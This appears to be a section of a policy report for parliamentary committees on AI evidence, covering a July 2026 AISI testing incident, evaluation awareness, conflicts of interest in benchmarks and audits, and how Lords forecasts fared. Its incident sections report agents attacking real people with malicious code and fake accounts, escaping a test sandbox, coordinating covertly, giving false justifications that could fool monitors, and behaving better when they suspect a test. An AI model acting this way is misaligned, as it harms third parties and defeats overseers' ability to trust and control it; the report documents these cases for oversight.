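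Developers have become more cautious since the trial. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for biology, which concerns known types of chemical and biological weapon. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that tests of this kind would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. These threshold decisions are judgements about precautions, which a company can make without measuring uplift in a laboratory. Repeating the trial with current models and more participants would give a committee considerably more information.

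### The AISI incident of July 2026

Evidence about behaviour has changed more since the Lords inquiry than evidence about biology. One of the most closely studied cases happened at AISI. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of hacking ability. Testers had run the same security challenge 122 times across several models. They had allowed access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to find out the most the models could do.

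In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations without permission. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (AISI, 2026). AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no real-world harm.

The behaviour occurred in 10 of 122 runs (8%), with a 95% range of roughly 5% to 14% if the runs were independent. This figure comes from one challenge and one mixture of models, under permissive conditions, so it cannot reliably predict how often an ordinary customer's agent would attack a stranger. The ten occurrences do show that the behaviour was not a one-off.

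Narayan described several incidents from the same summer, at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as AISI. In one, agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through unintended channels. The minister cautioned that all the incidents arose in testing or development, and that in some the operators had set impossible tasks or told the models that they were in a simulation. The minister also said that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

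That offers reassurance that adequate defences exist, but less that people use them. The operators included two leading developers and the government's own specialists, and none had adequate controls in place. Narayan also told Parliament that the affected organisations had met their own countries' cyber security standards.

AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation and studied the model's actions and written reasoning. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid.

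In the experiments, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people. It therefore had the relevant information in some sense, but did not act on it. This counts against the defence that the model made an honest mistake and would have stopped if it had known that the people were real. In a separate assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

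Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other developers, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5. They also warned that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A person or program checking a model's reasoning for danger might accept the statement that nobody real is involved.

### When models suspect a test

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's recreated test, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training could be the reason. The models might instead have behaved well because they detected the test, in which case the improvement might not carry over to real use.

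A clean test result gives a committee much weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests and behaves better in them. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 5% of real tasks of a certain kind. If it behaved the same way in tests, the chance of 100 clean tests would be about 0.6%, so a clean result would be strong evidence of safety. But if it recognised 90% of the tests and always behaved well in those, it would fail only 0.5% of all tests. The chance of 100 clean tests would then be about 61%, so a clean result would be very weak evidence of how it behaves with customers.

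A model that suspects nobody real is involved may instead take more risks than it would in ordinary work, as a person might in a video game. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even though a company could argue that it doesn't count for this reason. Mythos 5 had bad reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and in July it drew that conclusion about real people. An agent working in a real company could make the same mistake.

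Bad results are usually more informative than good ones, because a model might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. An analyst who reports a good result should give the number of tests, how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test, and whether it behaved differently when it did. Even then, the model might have recognised a test without mentioning it. Records of agents doing real tasks in ordinary use would help, but developers and their customers hold most of these records.

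### The testimony of 13 October 2026

Four researchers gave evidence at the opening session of the inquiry by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Steven Adler of Guidelight AI Standards had both worked at OpenAI. The committee listed the other two as Aengus Lynch, an AI researcher, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at Resolution. It said afterwards that former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had described leaving over safety concerns.

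The most quoted remark came from Kokotajlo, who told members that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high". *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reported this and several other statements from the two former OpenAI researchers. These statements differ considerably in how a committee could check them.

| Statement to MPs | Kind of evidence | What could check it |
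|---|---|---|
| The industry's tolerance of risk is "catastrophically high" (Kokotajlo) | Personal judgement, based partly on a forecast | Agreed estimates of the risk, and a decision about how much is acceptable |
| OpenAI would not behave responsibly in creating superintelligence (Kokotajlo) | Personal forecast, informed by time inside the company | The company's later conduct |
| Staff felt pressure to tone down public statements, and some internal research and forecasts went unpublished (Kokotajlo) | Inside knowledge | Internal messages, the unpublished work, other employees |
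| People at OpenAI resisted describing the technology as "dangerous" (Adler) | Inside knowledge, up to late 2024 | Internal messages, other employees |
| An Anthropic employee saw a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity (a former OpenAI researcher) | Somebody else's forecast, at second hand | The employee's own explanation |

None of these statements is a measurement, but they have some value because an outsider could not have learned about unpublished research by testing a model. Testimony from former employees is probably most useful about specific events they witnessed. It is weaker evidence about the present. Adler, for example, left OpenAI in late 2024 and acknowledged that the culture might have changed since then.

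The forecasts need more explanation before members can use them. A 5% chance of AI "plotting against humanity" could refer to one existing model or to any future one, and it is not the chance that such a plot would succeed. Members would need a date and a definition to compare the figure with other people's estimates. Without these, it is mainly evidence that somebody close to the work was seriously worried.

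Adler also said that whether the technology is dangerous "does not depend on whether you call it dangerous". That also applies when witnesses call it safe, so members would need test results or incident records to decide between the two descriptions.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the researchers' evidence directly to the four companies. Lord Booth-Smith answered for Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon for OpenAI, Owen Larter for Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman for Meta. At least three of the four held policy jobs, so they were better placed to discuss proposed rules than to explain a test result. The companies did not present a common position. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, described "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe" in a statement the committee published the next day.

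That was the chair's paraphrase of the companies' position, and it concerns regulation more than the researchers' specific allegations. It does not show whether OpenAI withheld research, or whether its models are as dangerous as Kokotajlo believes. OpenAI could answer the allegation about withheld research by giving members a list of the research and forecasts it has decided not to publish since 2023, with the reasons for each decision.

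## Access to models, funding and conflicts of interest

A list of OpenAI's unpublished research would be more convincing if an outsider had checked that nothing was missing. But the outsider would need OpenAI's permission to look, and might hope to be invited back. To judge an analyst's independence, a committee should therefore ask whether the analyst sells models, who pays for the work, who decides what the analyst can see, who can stop or change the published version, and where the staff worked before and may work next. A group can be free of one of these pressures and heavily exposed to another.

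### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, was very hard for models when Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, though recent models score close to 100%. On 20 December OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed at the same time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known this.

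Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems and answers to anyone else.

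The contract also required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before naming the company publicly. Epoch AI asked for permission ahead of the November announcement but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. However, the contract did not prevent Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI accepted that it should have told them more systematically. The December disclosure also left out who owned the problems and who could see them.

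OpenAI had many of FrontierMath's problems and solutions before it announced o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. It could have gained an unfair advantage by training o3 on them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the two organisations had a verbal agreement against this. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders can't check because its training set is secret. A company could also benefit without training on the problems, for example by trying several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best.

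The 50 problems with secret solutions were supposed to deal with this. Besiroglu's comment gave the impression that they were already in use, but Epoch AI's later account described the set as still being finalised. The set therefore gave no protection when OpenAI announced its result. Critics noticed the difference between the two accounts, including bruce in *bruce's shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum.

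Even a finished set of 50 is a fairly weak check. If a model scored 25% on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI holds, and was then tested on 50 equally hard problems with secret solutions, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between the two scores. The comparison would expose a model that had memorised most of the answers, but would probably miss an unfair advantage of five or ten points. OpenAI would also have the 50 problems themselves, and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

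Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both to the public from the outset. It also began contacting existing contributors individually. It continued to take OpenAI's money, and in the same statement mentioned a further commission for even harder problems.

A committee should ask about funding for each piece of work, since it can differ within one organisation. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath from Epoch, which matters a great deal for a claim that OpenAI's model leads on that benchmark but has little bearing on the training cost estimates Epoch sent to the Lords in 2023.

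### What different kinds of access can support

An analyst with no special access uses the public product. A programming interface, or API, lets the analyst's own software send a model thousands of requests under controlled conditions, which is how testers run most benchmarks. An analyst with access to a model's internals can read or change its weights, for example to train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A few analysts also see a company's internal records, such as unpublished test results, staff surveys and logs of what its agents have done.

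| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | On this date, the chatbot refused all 300 harmful requests | The model would also refuse them without the company's filters |
| API | This version succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at these tasks | The model had never seen similar tasks in training |
| Model internals | The model failed at the task even after we trained it to stop refusing | The company watches its own agents carefully |
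| Internal documents and logs | The company's private estimate differs from its public one | Other companies would give similar figures |

An analyst can have one kind of access without the others. In 2026 METR, the research group behind the time-horizon measure, spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic. As Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. The timing of access also matters, because a tester who finds a fault before release gives the company a chance to fix it before customers are exposed.

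Public and private versions of a document can differ subtly. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this statement with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller number.

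### Who can remove evidence

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

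Readers can't check most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and the report discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

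An earlier METR review gave the company more control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But a veto is a more serious problem than redaction, because the public may never learn that a vetoed review existed. If a company blocked the most critical review out of every five, readers would see four fairly favourable ones and could reasonably conclude that outside reviewers were satisfied.

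METR disagreed with Anthropic even though the company controlled publication. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, an assessment that a committee could not have obtained from public tests.

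Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December because the missing information was commercially sensitive, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that commercial sensitivity was a reason to keep the material from the public but not from a committee.

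Byrne's second request deals with most of Anthropic's stated objection, since a committee can keep evidence confidential. The company might still worry about a leak from eleven members and their staff. Members would also need help interpreting the material. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together.

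The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a broader solution. One of his four principles, in the exchange of 30 November that Byrne published, was that independent experts should check whether developers are managing risks effectively, possibly from inside the companies. METR's experience suggests that access to the companies would not be enough, and that the experts would also need to be able to tell Parliament what they found.

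### AISI's access since 2023

AISI does not need the companies' money, but it does need their models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to let it test new models before release. By May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was concerned by reports that some had not done so. It asked the government for specific information, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*:

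- which models AISI had tested before release, how it had tested them and what it had found
- what the developers had changed as a result, and which requested changes they had declined to make
- which developers had refused access, and why.

These were good questions because the answers would show whether voluntary testing was making any difference. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government elected that July agreed that Britain needed legislation on the most powerful models and promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. Britain still had no such legislation more than two years after the election.

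Ministers have been reluctant to give details of individual models. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. The AI minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" (UK Parliament). On 3 December 2026 a Foreign Office minister said that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", without naming any (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

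The government's figure of over 30 models tested by AISI by October 2025 is hard to interpret because it includes tests both before and after release, and there is no total to compare it with. AISI would have tested about three-quarters of comparable models if developers had released 40 in that period, but about a quarter if they had released 120.

Early access also gives AISI no power to delay a release. In a House of Lords exchange in June 2026, a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before their launch, including some that could have allowed users to extract instructions for producing dangerous substances. The peer complained that Anthropic had released the models regardless, and the minister confirmed that AISI had tested them beforehand. To judge how serious this was, members would need to know whether Anthropic fixed the weaknesses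 before release, which is what the MPs had asked the government to disclose in 2024.

AISI has achieved a good deal through cooperation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, but warns that its access depends on goodwill and has been under threat. Anthropic's refusal to submit a model in September 2026 supports the warning.

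In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of independent verification. Solving one would not solve the other. With a legal right to test a model, AISI could learn what the model can do, but not whether the company's account of its own security and monitoring is true. Checking that would require access to the company's documents and logs. The committee also noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

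### Regulatory capture and the route into industry

Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to put the interests of the companies it oversees ahead of the public's. Even without bribery, officials who rely on companies for models, information and experienced recruits may gradually adopt the companies' view of a problem. They also have a reason to avoid a public quarrel with a company that could withhold its next model.

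In 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee considered the risk of capture "real and growing". It thought the developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that would benefit them. The committee recommended making competition an explicit aim of AI policy, and wanted stronger governance and transparency measures in the science department and AISI. According to ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*, it also feared that regulators would be "scrabbling to keep up" with the technology, which would make them more dependent on established companies.

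A claim that suits a company's commercial interests can still be true. A developer of closed models has a reason to emphasise the dangers of open ones, but nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. The committee has to find out who has tested the claim, which requires technical evidence from somebody on neither side of the dispute over open models.

Matt Clifford's appointments raised a related problem. He had built the taskforce that became AISI, and from January 2025 he was the prime minister's unpaid adviser on AI opportunities. The government published his outside interests and the measures agreed to manage them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025). In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to lead its dealings with governments outside North America, and planned to remain chair of ARIA, the public research funder. ARIA was an Anthropic customer, as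 The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported.

In a letter of 4 September, published by the House of Commons, Dame Chi Onwurah called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". She identified a real weakness in it when she asked about leaks and recusal. Clifford could avoid influencing ARIA's decisions about Anthropic by recusing himself, but as chair he might still learn which research ideas looked promising, or what Anthropic's competitors had offered, in discussions that did not mention Anthropic.

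Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September, five days after news of the Anthropic job. Byrne wrote to the business secretary the same day (Business and Trade Committee, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026). He asked when the minister had learned of the job, what the arrangement with Anthropic had involved, and how the department had assessed the conflict. He also asked whether the department had considered how the arrangement would look to Parliament and the public, whether it would publish its advice, and whether it would review the rules on moves between senior public roles and technology companies.

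ARIA said the department had formally reviewed the arrangement and agreed robust safeguards. Anthropic said Clifford had not been involved in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company. The Next Web noted that nobody had alleged improper conduct. The department's confidence in its safeguards still did not satisfy Parliament, partly because members had not seen the assessment behind it. At the minister's request, Clifford agreed to stay at ARIA until 6 November while the government looked for a successor.

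Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who established AISI, has also taken a paid role at Anthropic, as a senior adviser. The official committee that advised former ministers on new jobs considered the case in 2025. In *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, it reasoned that Sunak had not had access to government information for 14 months, and that officials knew of no information that would give Anthropic an unfair advantage. It added that it was hard to show that everything a prime minister had known was out of date. Sunak had confirmed that the role would not include advice on specific UK policies.

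These appointments are not evidence that AISI has been lenient towards Anthropic, and its investigation of the July incident was highly critical of an Anthropic model. But current staff can see that people who helped create the institute later worked for a company it tests, and a committee can fairly ask what rules apply to staff who want to do the same.

### How three groups compare

The ratings below are rough judgements based mainly on what each group or its partners have disclosed. They apply to particular pieces of work, not to everything the group does.

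| Question | Epoch AI, on FrontierMath | METR, at Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Weak: OpenAI commissioned the problems | Good: no payment from Anthropic, but free use of its models | Good: public money |
| Who grants access? | Good for released models, which Epoch AI can test freely | Weak: Anthropic | Weak: the developers, voluntarily |
| Who can stop or change publication? | Mixed: free to publish scores, but not to name the funder or share problems without permission | Weak: Anthropic could remove evidence, though METR could say so | Mixed: it published an account of its own incident, but ministers do not list the models it tests |
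| Where do staff come from and go? | Not covered in the FrontierMath statement | Not covered in the redaction summary | Mixed: recruits from industry bring expertise, but two of its founders went to Anthropic |

Combining these ratings into a single score would hide the information a committee most needs. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but that doesn't supply the missing evidence, and AISI's public funding doesn't help if a developer declines to send it a model.

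Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires outside evaluators to have expertise, hold no shares in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions address financial conflicts fairly well, but operational independence is harder for a team that studies data supplied by the company. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, so a committee might want to know what other business the two firms do together.

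### Outsiders, insiders and funders

If a committee trusts only analysts who have no relationship with any developer, it may get honest guesses that are less accurate than figures from people with a commercial interest. METR, which had seen Anthropic's compute data, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's acceleration. An outsider would have had to guess, as Epoch did about how efficiently developers used their chips when it estimated training costs.

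Access can mislead an honest analyst. The company usually decides which records to provide, and analysts who want access again have a reason to soften their criticism. Data from one company alone can also give an incomplete picture, because it doesn't show how the company's results compare with other developers'. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the estimates might differ because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

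Charitable funding avoids the commercial conflict but not every kind of influence. Epoch AI's main funder at the time of the FrontierMath dispute was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, according to Feedbagel's *Epoch AI criticized for delayed disclosure of OpenAI funding for FrontierMath benchmark*. A foundation has its own opinions about which risks matter, and it can influence which questions researchers study even if it never interferes with a result. If most grants went to research on catastrophic risks, a committee would receive careful measurements of dangerous biology but very few of other problems, such as errors in welfare decisions. Members can correct for this by asking who has studied the neglected questions. Governments also have priorities, as AISI's decision not to focus on bias shows.

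Funding, access and conflicts of interest matter more when other people cannot check the work. A reader can redo an estimate of training cost with different chip prices, whoever paid for the original. Anybody can see the FrontierMath scores, but very few people can inspect the problems, so it matters that OpenAI owned them. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat METR's analysis with the full evidence. A committee that uses the analysis has to rely heavily on METR's competence and honesty, and should say so.

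### What an analyst should disclose

The US Congress already makes outside witnesses disclose related government funding. For evidence about AI, payments from the developers are at least as relevant. A committee could ask each analyst for a short statement covering:

- money, shares and free computing or model use received from any AI developer in the past three years, with amounts
- the model versions and records the analyst saw, who chose them, and what the company refused to provide
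- who could delay, change or block publication, whether they did, and whether any conclusion depends on the missing material
- who owns the test questions, and who had seen the answers before the test
- which of the people involved have worked for a developer or are discussing a job with one.

For METR's work at Anthropic, the main points would fit into a few sentences:

Anthropic did not pay for this study but gave us free use of its models. We worked there for eleven weeks but did not have unrestricted access to its systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could remove confidential information from our report, and it removed most of the evidence we found most informative.

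Most of this was already in METR's published account. Epoch AI could not have disclosed as much in November 2024, because it did not yet have permission to name OpenAI. It could still have written that an AI developer had paid for the problems and that a contract prevented it from saying which one. A committee could then have asked the major developers directly.

Future jobs are harder to disclose, since analysts often don't know where they will work next. A committee could ask witnesses to report any job they accept with a developer within a year of giving evidence, and publish a note beside the original testimony. Without the note, later readers would have no easy way to learn about the job. The note would not prove that the evidence was biased, and most moves probably have innocent explanations.

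## What committees did with the evidence

The Lords committee answered its own question about the next three years with twelve forecasts in its February 2024 report, and cited the evidence for each in footnotes. Readers can therefore compare the forecasts with the evidence the committee received, and enough time has passed to check whether most of the forecasts were right.

### Answers to the three-year question

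Four of the bodies that replied expected fairly gradual change, though they disagreed about its direction.

| Contributor | What it expected by 2026 | What it wrote about sudden leaps | Forecasts with a footnote to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | Larger models, more open models, more connections to other software | Expected no major breakthrough, but thought larger models unpredictable | 2 of 12 |
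| Oxford Internet Institute | Steady progress on known problems | Could not rule them out | 1 of 12 |
| Royal Statistical Society | Larger and more efficient models, more images and sound, specialist models | Called any prediction somewhat uncertain | 3 of 12 |
| BCS | Smaller, more personal models | Thought they happened occasionally, without warning | None |

The Alan Turing Institute's forecast made an exception for breakthroughs that came from combining text with other kinds of data in one model. The Institute also gave two reasons to distrust the forecast. Companies published too little about their research for outsiders to see a breakthrough coming, and many new abilities had come simply from training larger models on more of the same data. Since nobody could explain why a large model wrote convincing poetry when a smaller one did not, they could not predict what an even larger one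 would do.

Bean and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute listed ten areas of research, such as cutting costs and letting models act on their own, and expected researchers to solve the known problems gradually. But they pointed out that the method behind modern language models was only six years old, so another breakthrough of the same size could come within three years.

The Royal Statistical Society thought that how companies built models into products would matter about as much as the models themselves. BCS disagreed with the others about model size. Nyamande wrote on its behalf that models were shrinking while their abilities grew, and that companies might soon include them in the operating systems of personal devices.

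Nyamande also called language models a distraction from the aim of improving AI's reasoning, and thought they only appeared to reason better. This view has held up poorly, given the reasoning models OpenAI released a year later and recent scores on FrontierMath. Nyamande's general warning about occasional leaps was more accurate.

The peers quoted the promise of "immense, tangible benefits to society" from OpenAI's submission. The promise has no date or quantity, so nobody could score it as a forecast.

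The call also asked how to predict progress better. The Alan Turing Institute suggested that the government collect data it could already obtain, such as records of large purchases of AI chips, and ask developers to share their computing use and test results. Bean and colleagues thought attempts to forecast the pace of research would probably fail, and that the government could do more by paying for the research it wanted. They cited an American defence programme that had rapidly advanced work on explaining AI decisions.

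### From submissions to footnotes

The committee cited at least one written submission in the footnotes to seven of its twelve forecasts. It cited the Royal Academy of Engineering for four of them, more often than it cited any of the bodies in the table.

Sometimes the committee adopted a contributor's view almost word for word. The Alan Turing Institute wrote that "Integration with other systems will increase", and the committee wrote that it "will grow". The committee left out the institute's caveat that most such efforts were still prototypes, and added, from another submission, that integration would happen faster than in earlier waves of innovation.

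Other footnotes are harder to match to their sources. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee predicted that smaller models would become attractive alternatives and that some might run on a smartphone, citing the Royal Statistical Society among others. But the society had predicted larger models, with more efficient designs to make them affordable. BCS had made almost the same prediction as the committee, but the committee did not cite BCS anywhere in the chapter.

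Two of the weaker footnotes concern claims that people could have tested. For the claim that some small open models did well on narrow tests but fell behind on broad ones, the committee cited a thread on Stack Exchange, a website where users answer each other's questions. For a forecast about models that control moving machines, it cited a survey of language model research but gave the web address of a different paper, about models that carry out scientific experiments. These mistakes make the claims harder for readers to check, though they don't make the claims wrong.

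The committee predicted possible leaps in ability and some automation of AI development. These were its most far-sighted forecasts, and it based them on a government paper, academic work and several blog posts rather than on written submissions. Two of the posts came from the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. An analyst can therefore influence a committee without submitting anything, if the staff already read the analyst's work.

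On leaps, the committee also went further than the Turing or BCS. It saw "a realistic possibility" of unexpected, game-changing ones.

Claims tended to lose their caveats as they moved towards the front of the report. In paragraph 4, language models are "likely to introduce some epoch-defining changes". In the executive summary, which far more people read, they "will introduce" such changes, without "likely" or "some". The committee's formal conclusion, that the effects will be comparable to the invention of the internet, has no footnote.

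The committee included Epoch's estimates of cost and data in the chapter on trends but left them out of the executive summary. It kept one caveat about cost, in a footnote. Parliament used the 55-million-fold growth in computing power to publicise the inquiry. The footnote to that figure wrongly gives the unit as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, although the figure describes the total number of operations in a training run.

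### How the forecasts turned out

The committee's three years ended in September 2026 counting from the evidence deadline, or will end in February 2027 counting from its report. The result is much the same either way. Most of the forecasts were right, but several were so vague that they could hardly have been wrong.

| Forecast of February 2024 | By late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Open models "unlikely to outclass" the best closed ones on a suite of benchmarks | Closed models led Epoch AI's index | Right |
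| Open models will proliferate | Chinese developers were releasing more of them | Right, but with no number to check |
| Smaller models will be attractive alternatives, and some might run on a phone | Phones ran them | Right on phones; "attractive" is too vague |
| Models will have more connections to other software | Agents browsed websites and ran programs | Right, but with no amount |
| Some improvement in areas such as memory and complex tasks is "highly likely" | Models completed much longer tasks | Right, but "some" is a low bar |
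| "Realistic possibility" of models controlling things that move | Researchers had already done this in 2023 | Too late to count as a forecast |
| "Realistic possibility" of unexpected leaps in ability | Progress sped up from 2024 | Probably right, with no agreed definition |
| Some automation of AI development "may occur" | Companies used AI to build their next models | It happened, but "may" can't be wrong |
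| The level of competition "remains uncertain" | | Not a forecast |

The first forecast is the best of them because the committee specified how to judge it. In November 2026 the top two models on Epoch AI's index were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and nobody outside those companies can download either. The gap between open models and the best models does not seem to have closed quickly. Ivanov found that the best open models had improved by 13.3 points a year on the index since early 2025, while Epoch AI's two estimates for the best models of any kind are 14 and 16.6 points a year. At the higher rate, open models would be falling behind by about three points a year.

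Open models have spread even so. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in November 2026 that models with downloadable weights were cheap and easy to adopt, and that AI from abroad could become widely embedded in the British economy. This broadly fits the peers' prediction that open models would appeal to people who did not need the most advanced abilities.

The forecasts about smartphones and moving machines were already out of date when the committee published. Google had put a small language model, Gemini Nano, on its Pixel 8 Pro phone two months earlier, in December 2023. Bean and colleagues had included PaLM-E, a Google model from March 2023 that could direct a robot, in their list of research.

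The committee deserves more credit for its forecast about automation. The peers expected AI to speed up parts of AI development considerably, with fewer people involved. None of the four submissions in the first table predicted this in its answer about the next three years. According to Byrne, the prime minister read MPs a letter in which AISI reported that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office warned that people might soon have little or no part in developing AI. The peers had mentioned this drawback of automation in half a sentence.

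Phrases such as "realistic possibility" can be turned into numbers. British intelligence analysts use a published scale on which "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, "realistic possibility" 40% to 50%, and "highly likely" 80% to 90%. The committee's chapter uses the same phrases without any percentages. If the peers meant the middle of each range, their Brier scores would be:

- 0.09 for the forecast that open models were unlikely to outclass closed ones
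- 0.02 for some improvement in areas such as complex tasks
- 0.30 for models controlling things that move, and 0.30 again for unexpected leaps, assuming that both count as having happened.

The average is 0.18, somewhat better than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score. Four forecasts are far too few to prove skill, and one had already come true when the committee made it. But the exercise takes only a few minutes, and if a committee printed percentages beside its forecasts, anyone could repeat it over many reports.

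### Compulsory tests and auditing standards

Two of the committee's recommendations depended especially on technical evidence. It wanted compulsory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. It also wanted accredited standards and common auditing methods, which it called the immediate priority for regulation. Without a common method, two auditors could both follow good practice and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

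The government's May 2024 reply did not lead to compulsory tests, and peers did not vote on them in that November's debate because the motion was neutral. The new government had promised legislation on the most powerful models, but in October 2025 ministers were still describing a voluntary system.

After the incidents of summer 2026, Byrne asked the government about its approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied in a letter of 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which commits it to no particular measure. Eight weeks later the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The ten gaps it listed included missing legal powers of access and missing safety evidence before release. The committee was asking for much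 the same thing as the peers, who had called voluntary commitments naive nearly three years earlier.

Standards have advanced a little further. The Prime Minister's Office says AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. But these are for discussion, whereas the peers wanted accredited standards "at pace". The Commons committee thought Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, which means testing and auditing AI systems. It also listed the lack of independent verification as a gap, so there may well be demand for auditors before there are rules for them to apply.

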